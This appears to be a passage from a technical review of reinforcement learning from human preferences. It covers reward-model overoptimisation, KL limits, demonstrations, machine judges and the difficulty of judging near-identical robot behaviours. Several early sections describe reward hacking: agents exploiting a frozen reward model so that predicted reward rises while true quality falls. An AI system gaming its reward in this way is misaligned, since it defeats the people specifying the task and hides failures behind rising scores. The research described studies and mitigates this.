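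Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons generally gave better true quality. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The backflip needed only 900 comparisons, presumably because a robot described by eleven numbers is much simpler to judge than a piece of writing.

Newer methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when another language model judges the quality. A quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than it is for either formula.

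### Fresh comparisons during training

The 2017 system already asked new questions throughout training, and there is good evidence that this remedy works. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When the judge kept answering, clips showing an exploit soon came up for comparison and lost. The exploit did not vanish immediately, however. In some runs the game score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes. Human judges also answered in batches about every six hours, and between batches the agent took about 1.2 million steps, enough to practise an exploit thoroughly.

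Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, a policy that moves a distance of 8 in one round gains 1.35. If it covers the same distance in four rounds of 2, it gains 5.78, because it never goes far enough with any one reward model to reach the decline. By this formula, more rounds always help, but Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must break down once the rounds become short enough.

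In the later simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a scripted judge, the gap between predicted and true quality shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed completely. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original policy. This discards any exploits the agent has learned, but also its other progress, so each round has less room to improve the policy.

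Fresh comparisons require a judge to be available throughout training, and they correct only the faults that the judge can see. In all these measurements, the scripted judge could not be fooled about true quality because it defined true quality.

### Limits on how far the policy may move

The alternative is to stop the policy from straying far from behaviour that the reward model has learned about. A common way is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

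r̂ − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. The policy followed the same curve of quality against distance but stopped earlier along it. A penalty can therefore prevent the decline in true quality, but in these experiments it did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

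Somebody still has to choose where to stop, and the peak is visible only to someone who can measure true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the limit should depend on the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the possible answers have independent qualities that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move no further than a KL divergence of K, the true gain is at most

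σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given instruction. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the instruction. Even someone who could identify the best of these would gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)), because the expected maximum of a group of bell-curve values grows very slowly with the size of the group. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a looser limit cannot raise this ceiling, and the policy may start to exploit errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. With p at 1, ten times as many comparisons, 10,000 instead of 1,000, raise the ceiling by about 14 percent.

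In this model, comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. Aouad and colleagues so also trained real reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a scripted judge and recorded the best true quality each could achieve. With their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for plain log M and 80.3 percent for √M. With noisy answers, log M fitted that reward model's results slightly better than √(log M) did. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns but barely distinguish the two logarithmic curves. They also used comparisons collected in advance and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so they do not show how far the limit could rise if fresh comparisons arrived during training.

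KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak in true reward and to pass it, so a safe limit for one method may be wrong for another. They point out that a small, targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a tight limit, while some large changes would affect neither the predicted reward nor the true one.

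Staying close to the starting policy kept the language models in these experiments reasonable because they had already learned to write sensible answers from human examples. But the backflipping robot, the Hopper, started with random torques, and a policy that stayed close to those would have kept it twitching on the floor. TRPO limited each update relative to the policy just before it, so the policy could change as much as it needed to over many small steps. The language-model experiments used a related algorithm, PPO, that also discourages large single updates. Gao and colleagues report that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for leaving the starting policy, though they do not know why. TRPO may have given the Hopper some of the same protection, but the 2017 experiments did not test this.

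## Learning from fewer human answers

Human judgement was already fairly cheap in 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The $36 would pay for roughly five hours of work at the US federal minimum wage. Halving the number of answers would have saved $18 a game.

A physical robot that has to learn many skills would take up much more human time. If each of 100 household skills needed 700 comparisons, as the standard robot tasks did in 2017, and each comparison took four seconds, the answers would take about 78 hours. Someone would also have to be available throughout training. The simulated Hopper completed its 70 hours of practice much faster than real time, but a physical robot cannot, and someone may have to tidy up after every failed attempt. It is therefore useful to reduce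 the amount of practice as well as the number of answers, but some methods reduce one by increasing the other.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

Comparisons convey information slowly. Each choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a person answering 750 an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, conveys at most 750 bits in that time. A person playing an Atari game chooses one of 18 actions 15 times a second, which could convey up to about 225,000 bits an hour. Many of those actions are predictable, since a player tends to keep moving in the same direction, but demonstrations could still save a lot of time.

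Ibarz and colleagues therefore started with recordings of an expert game tester. Their program first trained the policy to rate the expert's action above the alternatives in each recorded situation. It then let this policy play and fitted a reward model to 500 comparisons of the resulting clips. After another round of training on the recordings, the usual cycle of practice and comparisons began. The recordings stayed in the agent's store of experience throughout.

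Adding recorded demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, including the time spent on the recordings. A scripted judge gave the answers in most of these experiments, including those without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers did better than agents with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play almost never finds any points, comparisons alone produced no progress. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

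The program could also get some comparisons without asking a person, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert and assuming that the expert's were better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. It helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but worsened results in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best strategy of sending the ball through a gap to bounce around behind the wall.

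The average scores are less encouraging than the reduction in answers. The agents in this table had demonstrations, the free comparisons and 6,800 scripted answers.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Agent trained on answers | Agent trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
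| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro, where the expert was not very good, and in Enduro the demonstrations held it back. In most of the other games, it played far worse than the expert. The agent trained on the game score also fell well short of the expert in Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, so the answers were not the only problem in those two games.

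Human judges did clearly worse than the scripted judge in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips down when the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Judges also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this preference trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, whereas demonstrations gave agents consistent guidance about where to go.

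### Demonstrating with easier controls

An expert can only record a demonstration if the controls are usable. In Lunar Lander, a simple game, the player has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags, but it is easy to rotate too far and lose control. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) let the user build better controls first. The user looked through videos of random flight and labelled about 400 frames as good or bad examples of a useful state, such as being level and nearly still. A network learned to recognise that state, and a policy learned to reach it. After about an hour, the user had four policies to steer with: steady the craft, drift left, drift right and cut the engines.

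To demonstrate a landing, the user watched four short simulated videos of what each policy would do next, picked the best one, and repeated the process from where that video ended. The program treated each choice as a comparison of the chosen video with each of the other three. It then fitted a reward model and trained an agent on it, much as in the 2017 work.

Eight demonstrated landings, which took about 15 minutes of human time, were enough for the agent to learn to land in all three training runs, and the resulting policy landed successfully more than 90 percent of the time. With the same amount of human time, the 2017 method succeeded in only one of three runs. In the other two, the agent learned to hover and never produced clips that would have let the user express a preference for landing.

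That comparison leaves out the hour spent building the controls and is based on only three runs. It also doesn't show that plain demonstration takes less human effort than judging. An agent that only imitated demonstrations learned to land, but it often crashed or missed the target. The advantage came from letting a person decide what the agent would try next, so that their choices were about landing from the start. When people can already perform a task well with the available controls, starting with demonstrations may take less human effort, as the Q\*bert result suggests. The Lunar Lander method is harder to use on a physical robot, which cannot try four futures from the same moment.

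### Varied clips and recycled experience

A program can make better use of the judge even when nobody can demonstrate the task. *PEBBLE*, a 2021 system by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, has the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this period, the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, measured by the distance from a state to one of its nearest neighbours among the stored states. A Hopper trained this way would try new poses and speeds, so a judge's first comparisons would show more varied behaviour than a robot twitching on the floor.

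PEBBLE also rescores the agent's old experience whenever the reward model changes, as Ibarz and colleagues had already done with their Atari agents. A new human answer can therefore change the reward for a fall recorded hours earlier, and the agent can learn from that fall again. Rescoring reduces the amount of practice the agent needs, and it may also reduce the number of human answers, because the agent can improve more before the next question.

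The warm-up is a problem for physical robots. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, use a warm-up of this kind for the first 9,000 of 100,000 steps in a simulated robot-arm task. Without it, their first questions would have drawn on a single attempt. But they acknowledge that a robot exploring without feedback may do things nobody wants. Hitting the table does no harm in simulation, but someone would have to supervise a real arm during a period that is meant to save human time.

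### Answers from earlier tasks

People who judge a robot arm often care about the same things across tasks, such as whether it goes straight to the object and avoids unnecessary movements. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to carry these preferences over to a new task without asking people any questions about it.

The system learns from 100 human answers on each of a few earlier tasks. One network summarises each clip as a list of numbers, z. For every pair of clips, the program subtracts one summary from the other, and a second network compresses the difference into a point on a map. Training encourages the points from different tasks to cover the same region of the map and to keep enough information to predict which clip the person chose. A third network learns to predict reward from the clip summaries.

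On the new task, the program places unjudged pairs on the same map and matches them with judged pairs from the earlier tasks. The matching, a technique called optimal transport, looks for a correspondence that preserves distances, so that pairs close together in one set match pairs close together in the other. Each new pair then gets its answer from a weighted vote of the old pairs it matches. The program gives that answer a weight in training of

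w = v × exp(−D / D₀)

Here v is the winning answer's share of the vote. D measures how badly the second network reconstructs the new pair, which indicates how unfamiliar the pair is, and D₀ is the average D for pairs from the earlier tasks. An answer with 80 percent of the vote gets a weight of 0.29 if D equals D₀, and 0.11 if D is twice D₀.

Wang and colleagues report that, on simulated tasks, agents trained this way matched or beat agents trained on a scripted judge's answers about the new task, and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. They attribute this partly to the head start from the pretrained reward model. When the earlier answers were about a different type of robot, success rates fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

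The paper's abstract misleadingly says the comparison is with methods trained on "real human feedback", when the strong competing method learned from a scripted judge's answers. The only competing method given human answers about the new task normally learns from around 10,000 answers about earlier tasks. Here it had 100 for each earlier task and 100 for the new one, and it did poorly.

With three earlier tasks, people had given 300 answers before the new task began, so the method reduces the total number of answers only if those 300 serve several new tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when a new task depends on a quality that played no part in the earlier ones. The Hopper would presumably learn little about backflips, for example, from judgements about hopping forwards.

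### Training without a reward model

The methods so far all fit a reward model and then train a policy on its scores. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Joey Hejna, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, including Knox, removes the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It builds on the idea that people judge a clip by regret rather than by summed reward.

If training includes an entropy bonus of strength α, the best policy chooses good actions more often than bad ones in a precise way:

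A = α log π(a | s)

A is the advantage of action a in situation s, which is its regret with the sign reversed. So the policy's own probabilities already measure how good each action is. Let L₁ be the sum of log π(a | s) over the actions in the left clip, and L₂ the same sum for the right clip. Leaving out discounting, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the left clip is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(α(L₂ − L₁)))

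This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model for rewards, with the policy in place of the reward model. If L₁ is −10, L₂ is −12 and α is 0.5, P is 0.73. When the judge chooses the left clip, training makes the actions in that clip more likely relative to those in the right clip.

This turns the problem into fitting a network to recorded answers, which is simpler and usually more stable than reinforcement learning. It also leaves no separate reward network for the agent to exploit. But it gives up the main advantage of a reward model, the ability to score behaviour nobody has judged. A Hopper trained this way could learn nothing from 70 hours of unjudged practice. The formula also depends only on the difference between L₁ and L₂, so training can satisfy it by making the actions in both clips less likely, which leaves more probability for actions that appear in neither clip.

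*SP3O* keeps the practice and asks for new answers as the policy changes. Assmus and colleagues have the judge answer many times about each pair of clips. If a fraction f of the answers favours the left clip, the program estimates the difference in value as

D = log(f / (1 − f))

If 40 of 50 answers favour the left clip, D is log 4, or about 1.39. The program makes the actions in the left clip more likely, with a strength proportional to D, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Unlike some earlier methods without a reward model, this method allows for chance in the environment and for clips that start from different states. In tests on three simulated robots, at least one version of SP3O beat three rival methods that also lack reward models on the longest tasks.

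A scripted judge gave all the answers in the robot tests, which needed more answers than a person could give. Each run had 100 policy updates, with 50 simulated answers for every pair. For attempts of 1,000 steps and clips of 50 steps, the sampling rule gives 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million answers per run. A person taking four seconds per answer would need 5,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest reducing the number of answers by adding a model that predicts preferences, but note that this could bring back the problems of a reward model.

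If the human judge has an hour to spare, the reward model is still worth using despite its faults. Methods that work from a fixed set of recordings, such as *Contrastive Preference Learning* and the whole-clip updates in *PAWS*, make more sense when plenty of varied behaviour already exists and further practice is expensive.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so it can replace the person who answers the comparisons. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives such a model two images of a robot's workspace and a description of the goal. It uses one prompt to have the model analyse the images and another to have it judge which is closer to the goal. The program then fits a reward model to the answers in the usual way.

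Katkuri and colleagues wanted more information from each request, so they asked a model called GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to such rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The judge picks the best image, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three images with predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

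P = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

The model ranks five images in a single request, which gives ten pairwise comparisons. The table shows average success rates for three simulated robot-arm tasks, over five training runs per method.

| Source of reward | Requests per run | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL-VLM-F*, two images | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
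| Two images, one request | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of four images | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of five images | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings look better than pairs in Door Close, but results varied so much between runs that the gap could easily be chance. Katkuri and colleagues also tested whether the Plackett-Luce formula did better than splitting the same rankings into pairs. It did in only one of nine comparisons, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the nine tests. With a single ranking of three images per round, or 182 requests in all, success at opening the drawer averaged 49 percent and ranged from 0 to 85 percent.

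A machine judge was good enough to train agents to open a drawer, but agents it trained to close a door succeeded only about half the time at best, while those trained on the true reward always did. The machine's answers may have been wrong, or there may have been too few of them. A scripted judge answering the same questions would have separated these explanations, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't measure how often the machine agreed with a person.

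Wang and colleagues checked the answers in *RL-VLM-F* against those of a scripted judge that knew the true reward. They found these answers less accurate than the ones their own method transferred from earlier tasks. They also report that the accuracy of *RL-VLM-F* fell sharply when the earlier tasks involved a different robot. This is puzzling because *RL-VLM-F* does not use the earlier tasks, so the drop needs an explanation before it is treated as evidence against machine judges.

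Machine judges also need favourable conditions. Katkuri and colleagues made the robot transparent to keep it from blocking the view, and tried various camera positions because the models were sensitive to the angle. The models performed poorly on grasping tasks, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test. The models also received only still images, which are enough to judge a drawer task but not a backflip.

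In these experiments, the simulator could check whether the door had closed, so the failures were obvious. A new behaviour such as the backflip has no such test. If the machine judge misinterpreted the description, the reward model would learn the same error, and the predicted reward would rise anyway. A person therefore still has to watch some of the results, even if a machine makes every comparison.

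### Preference learning on physical robots

In 2026, two groups tested policies learned from preferences on physical robot arms, and each saved human effort in a different way. Wang and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, using answers transferred from earlier tasks, and then ran them on a Kinova Jaco arm. The arm stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 trials and put an object into a container in 6 of 10. With policies from PEARL, an earlier transfer method, it succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 container trials. Ten trials per task is a small test, but the difference is large. Nobody had to answer questions about the arm's own attempts, but someone had to build a realistic enough simulation of each task.

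Torne and colleagues trained a policy on recordings from a physical Franka arm, and human judges compared the recordings on separate criteria. They ruled out the kind of reinforcement learning used for the Hopper because it needs too much practice. Instead, the policy learns to reproduce all the demonstrations, good and bad, with their scores on each criterion as an extra input. To get good behaviour, the user runs the policy with high scores as that input. The robot's new attempts then join the recordings, and the judges compare those too.

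This policy can combine qualities that do not appear together in any single recording. In a simulated test, the recordings included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left-hand peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers asked for both "right" and "fast", the robot placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than in any of the recordings.

The large gain from separate criteria on the physical arm is based on 20 trials per method for each of the four tasks. Agents rewarded only for complete success learned to put the tableware in the right places, but they often dropped the plates. The benefit of separate criteria was much less clear in one of the simulated tasks, rearranging objects. Agents trained with them succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the same number of overall preferences, and the margins of error overlapped.

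The method mainly reduces the amount of practice the robot needs, which for a physical arm is often harder to get than human answers. It does not need fewer answers than the 2017 work, since the toast task alone took more than the backflip.

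## When two behaviours are too alike to tell apart

At the start of training, almost any two clips differ enough for the judge to choose between them. For example, the Hopper falls on its face in one and on its back in the other. After several hundred answers, both clips may show a complete backflip with an upright landing. People can only teach distinctions they can see, and Amodei told Wiblin that the person sees "more and more subtly different examples".

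Clips become more alike later in training because most of the agent's attempts are small variations on the same movement. Evaluators in the 2017 program received the fewest questions during this period, when the choices were hardest.

Suppose two clips from late in training show nearly equal backflips. The robot lands leaning 3 degrees from upright in the left clip and 5 degrees in the right one. The left flip is slightly better, but a judge who sees 1.5 seconds of video may well choose the one on the right.

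### How much a close comparison is worth

Write Δ for the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. With the usual 10 percent allowance for random answers, the chance that the judge chooses the better clip is

p = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The formula H(p), which gave the ceiling of 900 bits for the backflip, measures how unpredictable an answer is. That is the wrong quantity for close pairs, because a judge who tosses a coin gives completely unpredictable answers that contain nothing about the flips. If each clip was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, an answer's information about which one it is comes to

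1 − H(p)

| Reward difference Δ | Better clip wins | Bits per answer | Answers needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 0.65 | 3 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.13 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.035 | about 55 |
| 0.2 | 54.5% | 0.006 | about 330 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0015 | about 1,300 |

If the early falls differ by 4 points and the late flips by 0.2, nine hundred answers about pairs like the falls would supply about 580 bits of information, while the same number about pairs like the flips would supply only about 5. At four seconds an answer, finding out which of the two flips is better would take about 22 minutes. When the difference is small, halving it quadruples the number of answers needed.

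The calculation assumes that the judge has to choose one of the two behaviours and that repeated answers are independent. A person who sees the same pair 330 times will remember it, so the answers would have to come from different people or from other pairs that differ in the same way. In practice the reward model pools answers across pairs, so if many pairs differ in how upright the landing is, it combines those answers and nobody has to judge the same pair twice.

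The formula also assumes that even a tiny difference slightly affects the judge's choice. If people can't see differences below some threshold, p is exactly one half for those differences, and no number of answers will help. Repetition also doesn't correct a judge who makes the same mistake every time.

### How people do on close pairs

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, checked whether people make more mistakes when two clips are more alike. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, chose the better clip in each pair, and compared their choices with the true reward. The smaller the difference in reward between the clips, the less often their choices matched the true reward.

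The researchers did the judging themselves. They compared only 60 pairs of clips for each size of difference, so an agreement rate of 75 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Disagreement with the true reward also doesn't prove that a judge missed something, because a slightly different idea of the goal is enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal clips.

The instructions gave judges little help with close pairs. For the running cheetah, judges were to prefer the clip in which it ran faster or, if the speeds were similar, the one in which it travelled further. In clips of equal length, distance is average speed multiplied by time, so the tie-breaker measured almost the same thing as speed.

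The clearest failure with human judges in the 2017 experiments was in Q\*bert. The agent never learned to beat the first level, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that confusing clips may be the reason. To finish a level, the player has to hop around a pyramid and change the colour of every cube. A 1.7-second clip shows only a few hops, and the judge has to watch two clips for each comparison.

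Still, this was a single run, and the researchers did not test their explanation. The contractors' differing standards and irregular hours could also have contributed. In the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, where the agent also had recordings of expert play, human answers did clearly worse than scripted ones in three games, and Q\*bert was not one of them.

### Scripted judges with human failings

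People are too slow for large numbers of training runs, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote scripted judges that imitate human weaknesses. Each one starts from a known reward and departs from perfect judgement in one way:

| Scripted judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Picks the clip with more reward, but reverses one answer in ten |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model |
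| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards differ by less than a threshold |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10 percent less weight than the step after it |

The stochastic judge follows a version of the formula with one extra constant:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

β sets how sharply the judge discriminates. At β = 0 the choices are pure chance, and as β grows the judge becomes infallible. The experiments used β = 1.

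Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. The agents often did poorly with the Mistake and stochastic judges, even though the reward model had exactly the right formula for the stochastic judge's behaviour. Each of the stochastic judge's answers contained less information about which clip was better, though the answers weren't misleading on average. This probably explains much of the drop in performance.

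The Mistake judge poorly imitates a person comparing two similar backflips, because it is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. Mu and colleagues therefore used a judge in *S-EPOA* that answers at random only when two attempts are close. It compares the total rewards of the full attempts the clips came from, and counts them as close if they differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average. With that fraction at 10, 20 or 30 percent, several established methods became unstable or failed on some of the walking and running tasks.

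Failing to tell two similar flips apart can hinder learning, because a gap of almost 30 percent is not trivial, and an agent that improves in many small steps needs a judge who can recognise at least some of those steps.

### Why the program may ask about close pairs

The 2017 program sent the judge the pairs on which its three reward models disagreed most. Mu and colleagues argue that this rule tends to select pairs with nearly equal rewards. Suppose one model underestimates the difference in reward between two clips by 1 point, another gets it right and the third overestimates it by 1 point. Without the error allowance, their predictions are as follows.

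| True difference | Predicted chances that the better clip wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 0.31, 0.55, 0.77 | 0.035 |

The models are equally wrong about both pairs, but their disagreement is more than 100 times as large for the close pair. The formula is steep near a difference of zero and almost flat at 4, so the same error changes the prediction much more for the close pair.

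The proof in *S-EPOA* treats each model's errors about the two clips as independent, which is doubtful for flips that look alike. A network that overrates one flip by a point will probably overrate an almost identical flip by about as much, so the errors cancel. All three models then predict roughly 50–50, and the rule skips the pair. The argument applies better to clips that look quite different but may be worth about the same, such as a high flip with a shaky landing and a low flip with a steady one.

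Mu and colleagues also found that their scripted judge, with its threshold at 30 percent, could tell apart only 24 to 36 percent of the pairs the program selected by disagreement, depending on the task. It guessed on the rest. They did not report the figure for randomly chosen pairs, so we can't tell from this count whether selecting by disagreement was worse than choosing at random.

*B-Pref*, however, reports that on a four-legged walking task with 2,000 questions, selecting questions by uncertainty led the Equal judge to declare more ties than other selection rules did. The agents trained this way still earned more reward.

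The two results are consistent if forced guesses cause the damage. The judge in *S-EPOA* had to guess, but the Equal judge could call a tie. Suppose three models estimate the difference at −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2 when the true difference is close to zero. A tie corrects the models that are furthest off, while a guess pushes all three in an arbitrary direction.

Nabail and colleagues try to separate uncertainty caused by missing information from uncertainty caused by noise. Their measure, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, takes the uncertainty of the reward models' pooled prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. If every model gives the two clips in a pair even odds, the result is zero and the program can choose a different pair. But if the models make confident, conflicting predictions about a close pair, the measure treats their disagreement as missing information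 and would not keep that pair from the judge. The method also favours clips with high predicted reward, so it may pair more of the agent's best attempts, which are also the most similar.

### Ties, skipped pairs and suspicious answers

Judges do less damage to the reward model on close pairs if they can call a tie. Suppose the model already gives the left flip a 55 percent chance of winning. If a judge chooses left, training raises the left flip's reward sum relative to the right's with a strength of 0.45. If the judge chooses right, training pushes the other way with a strength of 0.55. A tie pushes the two sums together with a strength of only 0.05. Two judges who guess differently would produce large pushes in opposite directions, while two ties would barely change the model.

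On the harder four-legged task, agents trained by the Equal judge even did better than agents trained by a judge who always picked the clip with more reward. One likely reason is that the perfect judge gives the same answer whether the difference in reward is small or large. A tie shows that the difference is small.

Lee and colleagues found that the Skip judge also beat the perfect judge on this task. They once describe this judge as skipping "queries with similar behaviors", but they define it as skipping pairs in which both clips are poor. The result therefore supports letting people skip a pair of poor clips, but has little bearing on two good flips that look alike.

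Calling a tie can also hide a slight preference. If people slightly prefer the 3-degree landing, enough forced choices would eventually reveal it, whereas consistent ties train the reward model to score both landings equally. A tie is appropriate when the difference is too small to matter, but skipping the pair is safer when the judge suspects a difference and cannot identify it.

Looking for wrong answers afterwards is unlikely to help with close pairs. *RIME* (2024) presents a method for noisy preferences that finds suspect answers by their high loss. With a difference of 0.2 and the 10 percent allowance, the loss is 0.79 for a wrong answer and 0.61 for a right one, so the wrong answer doesn't stand out.

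### Asking clearer questions

Instead of coping with bad answers, a program can try to avoid pairs that people find hard. *S-EPOA* does this by having the agent practise a range of distinct behaviours, which the paper calls skills, before the judge answers anything. A network estimates how much reward each skill earns. The program then picks the pairs with the highest

(1 + skill gap) × (1 + disagreement)

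where it rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A pair with no gap and the maximum disagreement scores 2. A pair with a gap of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.4 scores 2.52, so the judge gets that one instead.

With this rule, the scripted judge could tell apart 48 percent of the pairs for a running cheetah, up from 33 percent. For a running four-legged robot, the share rose only from 25 to 29 percent. In a small human test with 60 answers per method, people's choices also matched the true reward more often when S-EPOA selected the pairs.

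Clearer questions were probably only part of the reason S-EPOA's agents also did better. They practised for 500,000 to a million steps before the first question, while the PEBBLE agents they were compared with practised for 9,000. The researchers' own tests show that the early practice helped even with the ordinary selection rule. S-EPOA also kept its lead when the judge made no mistakes.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for agents that learn from a fixed collection of recordings. The judge can answer that two clips are too similar to compare, and the program uses that answer to train a network that places every clip on a map. Training moves two clips closer together if the judge could not compare them and further apart if the judge could.

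A second rule organises the map by quality. It takes any two pairs that the judge has ranked, moves the winners closer together, does the same for the losers, and moves the winners away from the losers. Because the rule uses two of the judge's answers at a time, 100 answers supply 4,950 examples. The program then finds which distances on the map have usually produced clear answers, favours new pairs at those distances, and uses disagreement to choose among them.

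CLARIFY beat five rival methods on all nine simulated tasks when the scripted judge skipped many close pairs, and on eight when the judge skipped more. The table gives success rates for four robot-arm tasks in the harder setting.

| Task | CLARIFY | Best rival | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 79% | 63% | 77% |
| Open a drawer | 79% | 65% | 99% |
| Use a hammer | 29% | 14% | 72% |
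| Insert a peg from the side | 23% | 24% | 88% |

The gains over rival methods are substantial on the first three tasks, but the last two rows show that an agent trained with clearer questions can still perform far worse than one trained on the true reward.

Asking judges only clear questions does not solve the problem of close pairs either. Suppose they compare each of the two late backflips with a clumsier third one, which is 2 points worse than the left flip and 1.8 points worse than the right. By the formula, the left flip wins 84.3 percent of its comparisons and the right flip wins 82.2 percent. Telling these percentages apart would take about 1,800 answers for each flip, while comparing the two flips directly would take 330.

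Comparing clearly different behaviours can help the reward model rank similar ones, if it generalises from those comparisons. Judges will easily choose a landing that leans 3 degrees from upright over one that leans 25, and the model may learn that less lean is better throughout the range. It can then rank 3 degrees above 5 without a human comparing them. This fails when the pattern doesn't hold between similar behaviours. For example, more height may improve a low flip but make a very high one land too hard.

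### Showing the judge more

A longer clip can turn a small difference into a noticeable one. If the left flip is better by 0.2 points every time, five flips in a row differ by a full point. Each answer then carries about 22 times as much information, so 15 answers tell us as much as 330 answers about single flips. Some of the agents that Gandhi and colleagues trained did two backflips in eight seconds. At that pace, five flips take 20 seconds, so the 15 answers need about 5 minutes of watching, compared with 22 minutes for the 330.

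Longer clips make more sense late in training, provided that the better policy is better on most flips and the judge takes all of them into account. The Myopic judge would gain almost nothing from them, because it gives a step less than 1 percent of full weight once 44 more steps have followed it. The 2017 finding that longer clips were less helpful per frame does not rule out a benefit late in training, because it covered ordinary training, including early clips in which a second or so is enough to see which is better.

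Slow motion does not change the reward difference, but it could help the judge see it, which would correspond to a higher β. If playing the flips at quarter speed hypothetically raised β from 1 to 4, a difference of 0.2 would be as easy to judge as a difference of 0.8 at normal speed, and a little over 20 answers would be enough. Researchers could measure the real effect by showing people pairs with known rewards at both speeds.

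Marking up the video could help even more. A line drawn along the torso, with the angle printed beside it, would make the difference between 3 and 5 degrees obvious. But a program that can print the angle can also include it in the reward, so the judge may only be repeating a number the computer already has. Mark-up is most useful when the designers know that something may matter but don't know how much weight to give it.

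Machine judges may also struggle with small differences. Katkuri and colleagues considered tasks with "minute visual changes" at completion undesirable for their vision-language model. That was sensible for a first test of their method, but it doesn't show how well such judges would compare the pairs of similar behaviours that appear late in training.

### More judges and narrower questions

Asking several people cancels out some careless errors, but a small panel helps little on a very close pair. If each judge has a 54.5 percent chance of picking the better flip, the majority of five independent judges is right only about 58 percent of the time. Judges may also want different things. If one cares about height and another about the landing, their disagreement isn't random error, and a majority vote hides it.

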